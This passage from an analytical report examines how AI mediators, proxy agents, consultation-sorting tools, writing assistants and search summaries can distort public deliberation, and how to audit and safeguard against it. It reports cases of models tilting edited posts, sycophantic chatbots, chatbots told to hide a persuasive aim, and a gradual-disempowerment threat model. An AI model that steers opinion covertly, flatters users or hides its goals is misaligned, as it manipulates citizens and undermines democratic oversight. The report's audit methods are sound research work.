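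Tessler and colleagues expect blandness to get worse in large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then doing the same for clusters of ten tables until one statement remains. People could check the statement at every level. But if 20 of the 1,000 hold an unusual view, they will be spread across about 18 tables, nearly always one to a table. If each table's statement leaves out views held by only one person, theirs will disappear in the first round. The researchers say the method still needs testing, and it would also need a rule for passing dissent on to the next level.

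### Agents that speak for citizens

An agent goes further than a mediator because it can take part in a discussion without the citizen being there. Low, Duys and colleagues built the public website Habermolt to study this (*Habermolt*, 2026). On the site, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions at intervals the user sets, writes an opinion for them and ranks the statements that other agents propose. Users can read and correct everything it does.

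The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means identical text, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on software of their own choice were no less alike (0.747). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that the models' standard answers were displacing what the users thought. If so, 54 opinions may reflect the independent judgement of far fewer than 54 people.

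Correction did little to fix this. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, despite weekly emails that pointed out the riskiest contribution. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether AI agents represent people equally. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents acting for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to each person's wishes. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Those that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to be more or less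 analytical made no significant difference.

Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans take part in three processes, each on a different topic. In one, participants argued for themselves among four AI agents. In another, they sent an agent to argue for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

| Process | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Average change in the person's own budget |
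|---|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 | 15.4 points |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 | 13.9 points |
| Giving views to a single AI | 6.1 | Not compared here |

On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct participation, and on perceived fairness they closed 82%. On the simple ratings in the table, they closed only about half. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt it "was steamrolled". Nobody in the study debated with other people, and participants were evenly split on how using agents would compare with doing so.

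Agents therefore look better than a single AI that writes the policy from everyone's comments, but worse than people taking part themselves. It is doubtful that they are good enough for a constitution. If two citizens each have one agent, they have the same number of votes, but the one whose agent is wordier and more stubborn may get more of what they want. People who send an agent also change their own minds less, and much of the value of deliberation comes from people reconsidering their views.

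### Sorting tens of thousands of responses

Most governments are likely to use AI first to sort public responses. Britain's Consult tool handled more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Staff also read the responses from major stakeholders themselves. The government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* explains that consultants could previously charge up to £100,000 and take months.

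*Consult*, a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how a model analyses responses to a proposal. The model labels each response as for or against the proposal and lists the topics in each batch. It then merges similar topics into a short list, rewords them neutrally and assigns topics to each response. Officials can edit the list.

The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts on almost 83% of the water responses, while the two groups agreed with each other on only 55%. This comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the chosen labels were right with how many correct labels were missed. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the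 groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult did less well in an earlier test on 200 responses to each of three questions, choosing the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two human reviewers.

So Consult seems to sort responses into themes about as consistently as people do. This doesn't show whether its list of themes is complete, which the team had tested on artificial responses with known themes. An overall score can also hide the loss of a rare theme, since missing every mention of a theme that appears in 2% of responses affects at most 2% of them. The checkers' 22 hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can have read only a fraction. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* confirms that the comparison with human reviewers used a sample.

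Britain's transport department uses a different safeguard, described in Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. People review the list of themes, and an AI tool then assigns a theme to a response only if most of several models agree. The models all come from Google's Gemini family, so they may make the same mistakes, and the tool was less accurate on responses from some demographic groups. Reviewing the list is a sensible use of scarce staff, because an error there affects every response.

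Polis, an online discussion platform, avoids much of the interpretation by asking participants to vote on each other's statements. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used it to collect the American public's principles for an AI developer's constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the groups:

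*score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree*

A statement with 95% approval in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57. If the first group has 700 members and the second 300, about 85% of all members approve, but the statement falls short of the 0.723 needed for a place in the constitution. This scoring protects smaller groups from being outvoted, but it also makes the result depend on the number of groups. A statement with 90% approval in every group scores 0.73 and passes if there are three groups, but scores 0.66 and fails if there are four.

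People still made many of the choices. The organisers wrote 21 opening statements, removed or merged others until 275 remained, and excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. They published the data and the calculations, so outsiders can redo the work with different choices.

### Ways a summary can tilt a decision

AI summaries are most likely to lose views that few people hold. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised opinions from thousands of Americans. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers asked 1,000 people per question whether their opinion differed from most people's. A scoring model trained on human ratings estimated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each opinion. The opinions of people who said they were in the minority scored lower with every summarising model, by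 up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the open-ended question about AI.

When software was used instead to find unusual opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so the effect is real but small on average. The scoring model matched individual human ratings only moderately well, so the exact figures are uncertain. Fewer than one in ten people counted as a minority on both definitions. An examiner who looks only for unusual wording will therefore miss many people who feel unheard, and some people with rare arguments don't realise their view is rare.

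The study also found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that. Perhaps a short summary has room for only a limited number of points. Whatever the reason, a model given all 40,000 submissions at once may not make good use of them.

Grouping positions by topic can hide a disagreement. Suppose 15% of participants want to limit presidential terms and 10% want to lengthen them, and the software puts both under "presidential terms". The summary can accurately report that 25% of participants raised the issue, and a drafter who wants longer terms can cite that figure as evidence of support. Consult separately records whether each response supports the proposal, but this helps only if the final report uses that record.

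A summary can cover every topic and still hide disagreement by softening the wording. Canada's government used four AI models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on its AI strategy, along with 32 reports from a committee of experts. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary with the reports, which the government had published. The experts had warned bluntly that Canada was slow and failed to turn research into successful companies, and some blamed the government's reliance on grants. Geist found that the summary instead presented balanced priorities with few trade-offs. His comparison relied partly on summaries by ChatGPT and Perplexity, and it can't show whether the models or the officials softened the language. The public's responses were not available for a similar check.

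BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* adds that the report did not give the number of people who held each view. The ministry required at least 90% of responses to be sorted correctly, but did not explain how it judged that. Under that requirement, up to 6,460 of the 64,600 responses could have been sorted wrongly, enough to hide several small themes.

The method can also make a statement bland. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement from the same opinions and found that none was best at both reflecting the participants and being specific enough to act on. Telling one model to be specific raised its score for usefulness to policymakers from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5, according to one AI judge. An official who prefers a vague mandate can therefore get one through the choice of method or instructions, without changing the data.

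Participants can game a system once they learn what it rewards. The agents in the November study gained influence by writing more and conceding less, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried that people would exploit this. The Habermas Machine gives minorities extra weight after the critiques, which might reward people who complain loudly, although the trials did not test that. Asking for rankings offers some protection, because people can exaggerate their preferences in a system that adds up how strongly each person feels, but a ranking doesn't record strength of feeling. Fake submissions, covered in the previous section, are a cruder way to gain influence.

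Whoever runs the system can bias the result through the rule that combines opinions. Suppose five people rate statement X at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all rate statement Y at 6. A rule that picks the highest average chooses X (7.4 against 6), while a rule that favours the least satisfied person chooses Y. Both rules are defensible, and researchers have tried both in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. An organiser could therefore choose the outcome by running both rules and announcing whichever result they prefer.

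Participants may not notice such a tilt. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told each participant that the decision had gone against them. Some first explored a display of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of those people describing their lives. This group trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, by 0.77, but their support for the policies hardly changed.

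The voices were real, but the researchers had picked the profiles so that supporters of the higher wage always saw a majority against it and opponents always saw a majority for it. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, then felt reassured on hearing their own recording. The study is good evidence that hearing other people's reasons helps losers accept a result, so participants' trust is a weak sign that the result was honest. The display also raised trust much less among people who had already given a 45-minute interview to an AI, perhaps because they felt more invested and minded losing more.

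### Auditing a summary

An audit should start with the original submissions. Two people read a random sample and write down the arguments they find, without first seeing the AI's list, since readers who know the list will tend to sort everything into it. The sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon views:

*chance of missing a theme = (1 − share of submissions that mention it)^(number read)*

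A theme that appears in 2% of the 40,000 submissions was raised by 800 people. If readers check 149 submissions chosen at random, the chance that they miss the theme is 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5%. If they overlook one mention in five, they need to read 186 for the same chance. But a single mention can look like one person's odd idea, so it is better to read enough to see the theme several times.

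| Aim, for a theme in 2% of submissions | Submissions to read | Time for one reader at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing it at least once | 149 | 7 hours |
| 95% chance of seeing it at least five times | 460 | 23 hours |
| Estimate its share to within about 1 point | 750 | 38 hours |
| Estimate its share to within about half a point | 2,800 | 140 hours |

The 22 hours that experts spent on the water responses would be roughly enough for the second row. Large omissions take much less reading to find. Since 15% of the submissions asked for a term limit, anyone who read 20 at random, about an hour's work, had a 96% chance of seeing the request at least once. The readers should also take a separate sample from "other", where a tool puts submissions that don't fit its themes. If a small region or language community matters to the constitution, they should sample its submissions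 separately too, because a view that almost everyone there holds could appear in under 1% of all submissions.

The next step is to follow each argument from the sample through the AI's records and into the published text. For the invented consultation, the results might look like this:

| Argument | Share of the sample | AI's records | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the courts independent | 31% | 30% | Present |
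| Limit presidential terms | 15% | Filed under "other" | Absent |
| Keep the existing constitution | 9% | 8% | "Some participants wanted more time" |
| Protect a regional language | 2% | Merged into "culture", 11% | "Participants valued culture" |

The three errors arose at different stages, so each needs a different fix. The software lost the term limit when it sorted the submissions and lost the regional language when it merged themes. The argument about the existing constitution is accurate in the records, so whoever wrote the summary, human or AI, softened it.

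The examiner can then compare how many common and rare arguments the summary kept. Suppose the sample contains 10 arguments that at least 5% of people made and 14 rarer ones, and the summary keeps 9 of the 10 but only 5 of the 14. The gap could reflect bias against minority views or just the summary's length limit. To find out which, a person should write a summary of the same length from the same sample. If it keeps 6 of the 14 rarer arguments, the length limit is the main problem, but if it keeps 12, the AI's summary left out arguments it had room for.

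As with a draft, the examiner can rerun the process with other models and reworded instructions. That won't reveal a weakness that the models share, and all 18 models in the American study served self-described minorities worse. The examiner can better test for a shared weakness by adding 800 invented submissions that make one distinctive argument to a copy of the data, then checking whether the argument appears in the summary.

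AI judges are a weak substitute for human readers here. In the American study, general-purpose models' ratings correlated at no more than 0.4 with those of people who rated the same summaries, where 1 would be perfect. Low and colleagues had two models judge whether a more specific statement represented participants better than a standard one. GPT-5.4 mini chose the specific statement 26% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 87%.

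An AI mediator needs one more check because it predicts how participants would rank its drafts and discards some before anyone sees them. The organisers should keep all the drafts and predicted rankings, and ask participants to rank a few discarded drafts alongside the winner. If participants often prefer a discarded draft, the predictions are wrong, and the examiner can check whose preferences the model predicted wrongly. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people the predictions about their own preferences so that they can correct mistakes during the discussion.

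Finally, the examiner can ask the participants. A general question about whether the process felt fair would have missed the rigged majorities in the losers' consent experiment, so it is more useful to show people the summary and ask them to point to the sentence that contains their view. A random sample of 200 participants would include only about four of the 800 who asked to protect the regional language, so the examiner should contact 100 of those 800 directly, along with 100 people who made a common argument. If 70 of the people who made the common argument can find their view but only 20 of those who asked to protect the language can, the summary underrepresents a minority view that was already easy to overlook.

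## Checking for a slow shift in opinion, and whether it could last

A bad AI summary distorts one consultation, and an examiner can check it against the submissions. Other AI tools influence the public all the time, by polishing the posts people write to each other, explaining posts to readers and answering questions in search engines. If these tools favour the same side of an issue, public opinion could shift over months or years even though nobody planned it and every vote was honest.

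### Tools that change what people say

Models that slant a draft they write from scratch also change text that someone else has written. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. They asked for a better post that kept the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

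Most of the models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B did so on every topic in the post-editing test, moving posts towards support for all but atheism. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models moved posts towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those they moved posts away from. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same directions, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text.

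The opinions the models gave when asked directly only moderately predicted how they edited posts (a correlation of 0.41). For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing. An examiner who only asks a chatbot what it thinks of the draft constitution could therefore miss a tilt in its editing. The stance scores came from software that classified about 87% of the original posts correctly, and Tsirtsis and colleagues would like human readers to check the result.

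Writers rarely correct such changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers made changes only 23% of the time, mostly minor ones. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and about half of those who did said it expressed their opinion better.

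About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged writers who had AI help to be 4.5 points more extreme on a scale of 0 to 100 and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had similar effects, and no two significantly distorted the same measure in opposite directions.

If supporters and opponents of the draft constitution both sound 4.5 points further from the middle, the average message stays where it was, although each side may think the other has become more extreme. The directional tilt that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured could move the average. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that human review wouldn't catch this tilt, at least when little is at stake. People may read more carefully before they sign a letter to an employer or a constitutional commission.

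Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration:

- Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not make them edit more or like the AI version less.
- Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no clear difference.
- Software that generated several versions and chose the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to use it.

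Distorted text was also more persuasive. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved people 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points for the paragraphs the AI had distorted most, and there was no detectable advantage for those it had distorted little.

### One instruction on a platform

A tilt can also come from the company that deploys a model. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts its model Grok to give background on a post. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it. They ran it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion, and collected 1,170 claims.

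When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% contradicted it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half agreed and only 4% contradicted it. The estimated gap in agreement was 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. One of them, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

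The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may have had no view on the subject. The test covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so it is weak evidence of how Grok explains posts on other issues. The method is the useful part for an examiner, but it works only if the platform discloses its instructions or lets outsiders test the finished product.

### Search summaries

Many people now see an AI summary above their search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health issues. Some pages had a summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none.

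Attitudes moved towards the summary by 0.25 standard deviations when it stressed benefits and 0.27 when it stressed harms. Support for related policies moved by 0.23 after a summary of harms, but the change after a summary of benefits (0.04) could have been chance. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, though its position made no detectable difference to policy support. On several measures, people who generally trusted AI moved further.

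The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real ones are slanted. In the invented referendum, an examiner would need to collect the summaries that voters saw, since the search engine may generate different ones the next day.

### How small tilts add up

Even a tilt of one point on a scale of 0 to 100 can have a growing effect, because people influence one another. The standard way to calculate this effect is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In each round of the model, everyone's opinion becomes a weighted average of the view they started with and the views they hear from others.

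Suppose people give a weight of 0.2 to their starting view and 0.8 to what others say, everyone has equal influence overall, and an AI tool raises every message by 1 point in favour of the draft constitution. The average opinion then changes like this:

*new average = 0.2 × starting average + 0.8 × (current average + 1)*

In the first round the average rises by 0.8. In the next round people write from their slightly changed opinions, the tool adds another point to each message, and the total rise becomes 0.8 × (0.8 + 1), or 1.44. The rise stops when another round no longer changes it. If the final rise is *d*, then *d* = 0.8 × (*d* + 1), so 0.2*d* = 0.8 and *d* = 4. In general:

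*final shift = tilt × weight on others ÷ weight on one's starting view*

| Weight on others | Shift after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9 |

In the invented referendum, 100,000 people would have to switch from No to Yes for a tie. If about 1% of the 5 million voters hold each position near the middle of the scale, every point of drift moves 50,000 people across the middle. A 4-point drift would switch 200,000 voters and turn a 48 to 52 defeat into a 52 to 48 win. After three rounds, the drift would have switched only about 98,000. The formula doesn't include the length of a round, so an examiner can't use it to work out whether the shift would take a month or five years.

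The example also assumes that every message passes through the tool and nobody learns to discount it. If only 60% of messages pass through the tool, the final shift falls to 2.4 points.

The version used by Tsirtsis and colleagues is more realistic, because their tool pulls messages towards its own position instead of always adding the same amount. Suppose it moves each message a tenth of the way towards 60. A public that starts at 50 gets a 1-point tilt at first, but the pull weakens as opinion approaches 60, and the average settles 2.9 points higher instead of 4. With a pull of this strength, the final shift is larger than the original tilt only if people give others a weight above about 0.53.

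The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the changes Gemma had made to real posts. When 60% of the simulated users had Gemma edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. The effect was greatest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, as in the invented referendum.

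Those simulations used measured tilts but modelled the spread of opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that confirming the amplification would take a large study on a live platform. Real people also hear news, argue offline and sometimes change their minds for their own reasons. The calculation is a good reason to look for drift, but it does not estimate how much has occurred.

### The lock-in hypothesis

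A shift that fades once people change tools is much less serious than one that sustains itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could produce the lasting kind. Companies train models on what people write and prefer, the models repeat those views to users, and users take the repetition as independent confirmation. The next model then learns from users who have become more confident, so the same evidence counts again and again. This could lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs dominates and the alternatives disappear.

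Their mathematical model has one AI and many users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The group locks in to a wrong answer if:

*number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1*

With 100 users, trust of 0.09 in both directions gives 0.81, and everyone eventually finds the truth. Trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, and the group grows more and more certain of something false. The risk would be greater in a country of millions if trust stayed the same, but an AI that learns from more people would probably give each of them less weight, as the researchers acknowledge. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any conversation between users.

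Qiu and colleagues then had 100 AI agents, running on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, play people who consulted an AI authority on four political questions. The authority based its own views on theirs. Over repeated rounds, the agents converged near one end of the scale on every question. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority.

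The real-world test used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between people and OpenAI's models, collected over a year through a third-party website. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards. For the heaviest 1% of users, the results on all six measures were consistent with updates reducing variety, but only two were statistically significant.

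Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, with good reason. Something else could have changed around the same dates, and what people ask a chatbot about is a poor guide to what they believe. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found differences between WildChat's users and those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

Fengming Liu made a similar claim about Reddit in August 2026, reporting that conservative users of two political forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), after repeating the analysis on all 6,056,593 comments. The original measure of similarity rose and fell with the length of comments, and conservatives' comments had shrunk from about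 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022.

When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the two groups did not reliably differ, and the date of ChatGPT's release did not stand out from more than 2,000 other dates. Left and right had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. This doesn't refute the WildChat result, which used a different measure, but that result is also worth testing against arbitrary dates.

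### Losing influence while keeping the vote

Lock-in could also come from institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because societies need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to people, even if elections continued. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent.

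In this account, culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed their believers tended to die out with their communities. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit and speed up the competition between ideas. The effects would reinforce each other, because companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence both public opinion and the law. Officials and firms could bring all this about without a plot, by each adopting the tool that works best for them.

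*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a cultural shift is hidden because it changes the wishes by which people would judge it. Complaints, boycotts and elections may then fail to correct it. For example, if a public gradually came to want a stronger president, a referendum would accurately record that wish.

People often change their minds about politics, and an examiner who treats every unwelcome change as capture doesn't respect voters. Relying on AI isn't proof of capture either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to an AI becomes disempowering if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. An examiner can look for a distorted picture by checking whether people who changed their minds know what the draft says.

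Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a stronger objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that gradual-disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People organise, strike, pass laws and turn against technologies, often before the feared change arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, though resistance could also fail.

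*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An examiner can therefore ask what it would take to undo a decision, which is easier to establish than whether the public's wishes are authentic.

### How long constitutions last

A temporary drift in opinion can have a lasting effect if it helps pass a constitution that is hard to amend. Suppose drift lifts support for the draft from 48% to 52%, the draft passes by a simple majority, and support then returns to 48%. If repealing a clause needs three-fifths of parliament and parliament mirrors the voters, opponents hold only 52% of the seats, which is too few to repeal it.

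Only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, according to the Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which introduces a book by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and identified ambitious leaders as a main threat to them.

The average lifespan of a constitution differs greatly by region. Jones (2025) calculated in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* that constitutions lasted a mean of 15 years in Latin America and the Caribbean and 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. None of the 25 countries in the second group has written a new constitution this century. Spain's 11 constitutions before 1945 lasted about 12 years each, while its present one dates from 1978. These figures cover only replacements, but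 a country can also change its constitution a great deal by amending it.

A slanted clause would probably not last for ever, but it could last long enough to matter. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a constitution with an even chance of lasting 19 years would have a 69% chance of lasting ten. Replacing the constitution wouldn't always correct the slant, since a leader might do it to gain more power. The clause could also come back if the next drafters use similar models.

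### Whether rival models cancel out

Competition between AI companies could prevent drift if their models disagree. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 issues and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly opposed them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly conservative, though that could have been chance.

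Suppose half the messages in the invented country pass through a tool that adds 1 point and half through one that subtracts half a point. The average tilt is 0.25. If people give others' opinions a weight of 0.8, the final shift is 1 point instead of 4, as long as users of the two tools talk to each other. If they don't, the two groups' opinions move further apart.

Competition between AI models protects the public only on issues where the models lean in different directions, so it offers little protection when seven out of eight lean the same way. The editing tests are more worrying still, because the models in them mostly leaned the same way. An examiner should therefore measure the lean on the particular clauses in dispute, since a country's five popular assistants may all lean the same way on presidential terms.

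### What to monitor

Monitoring of public opinion has to begin before the vote, because an examiner can't reconstruct earlier opinion afterwards. Regular polls of random samples, with the same wording each time, are the best record. With two polls of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.4 points, so they could easily miss a 4-point shift. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,450 people in each poll. Alternatively, 24 monthly polls of 1,000 people could detect a steady drift of about 3 points over two years.

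Polls can show that opinion has shifted but not why. To look for AI's influence, the examiner could record which way AI models lean on 20 issues, then track opinion on those issues over the next two years. If opinion moved the way the models lean on 15 of them, a match at least that strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the issues are unrelated, but opinions on taxes and welfare, for example, tend to move together. The examiner should also check how opinion was moving before AI tools spread, because models learn from public debate and may be following a trend that had already begun.

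**Variety of arguments.** A public can lose options even if its average opinion stays the same. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and AI contributions to New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Models made a wider range of arguments when asked for more variety, but a typical model still produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments people had made. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that the later stages of training made models mention some technical answers to climate change up to almost 50 times more often, while social and economic alternatives became rare.

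An examiner could draw 500 submissions or posts about the constitution every few months and count the distinct arguments. To avoid Liu's mistake, the examiner should keep the samples the same size with a similar mix of text lengths, have people read some of the texts instead of relying on a similarity score, and check whether any apparent break stands out against other dates. A falling count isn't always a bad sign, because people may have dropped arguments that turned out to be wrong.

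AI assistants can change during a campaign. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a test of bias in decisions about people three times over 13 months. A model with the same name had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, and companies gave between zero and six months' notice of changes.

A model's political behaviour can also change between versions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how evenly models responded to paired requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%, so newer versions were not reliably more even-handed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both conservative and liberal users in February, while Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, still did so for conservative users but not for liberal ones.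 Nobody can repeat the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

An examiner who questions each assistant every week should therefore record its version with every answer, and also test how it edits. For the invented referendum, the examiner could ask each assistant every month to improve 100 short posts for the draft and 100 against it. If the posts on both sides come back more favourable to a longer presidential term, the assistant is biased towards it. Human readers should judge the edited posts without knowing which assistant produced them or which bias the examiner expects.

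## Choosing safeguards for the process

An examiner who finds a missing clause or a dishonest chatbot after the vote can rarely undo the result, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They can focus on voters, the procedure or the companies that develop AI models, or work through the law. None covers everything. For example, a warning on a chatbot can't restore a term limit that was left out of the draft.

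### Labels and warnings for voters

The simplest proposal is to label text that AI has written. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest weren't told who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference to how persuasive they were, although almost 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

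Labels work no better in conversations with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and varied only what people saw beside the chat.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| An "AI-generated" card and banner | 13.1 points |
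| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI. The card with the instructions showed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had orders to hide its goal.

A warning can also work without describing the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to models that argued against their views. Some first read a short text explaining that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Also telling people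 which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly. That reduction was only about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, because the models moved people less in these experiments than in the British one.

Warnings may work less well when a chatbot agrees with its user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Those warned that it might validate them even when they were wrong trusted it less. But they were about as sure they were right as people who saw no warning, and no more willing to make amends. If this carries over to politics, a warning would weaken a Yes chatbot's arguments to No voters more than its efforts to get Yes supporters to vote.

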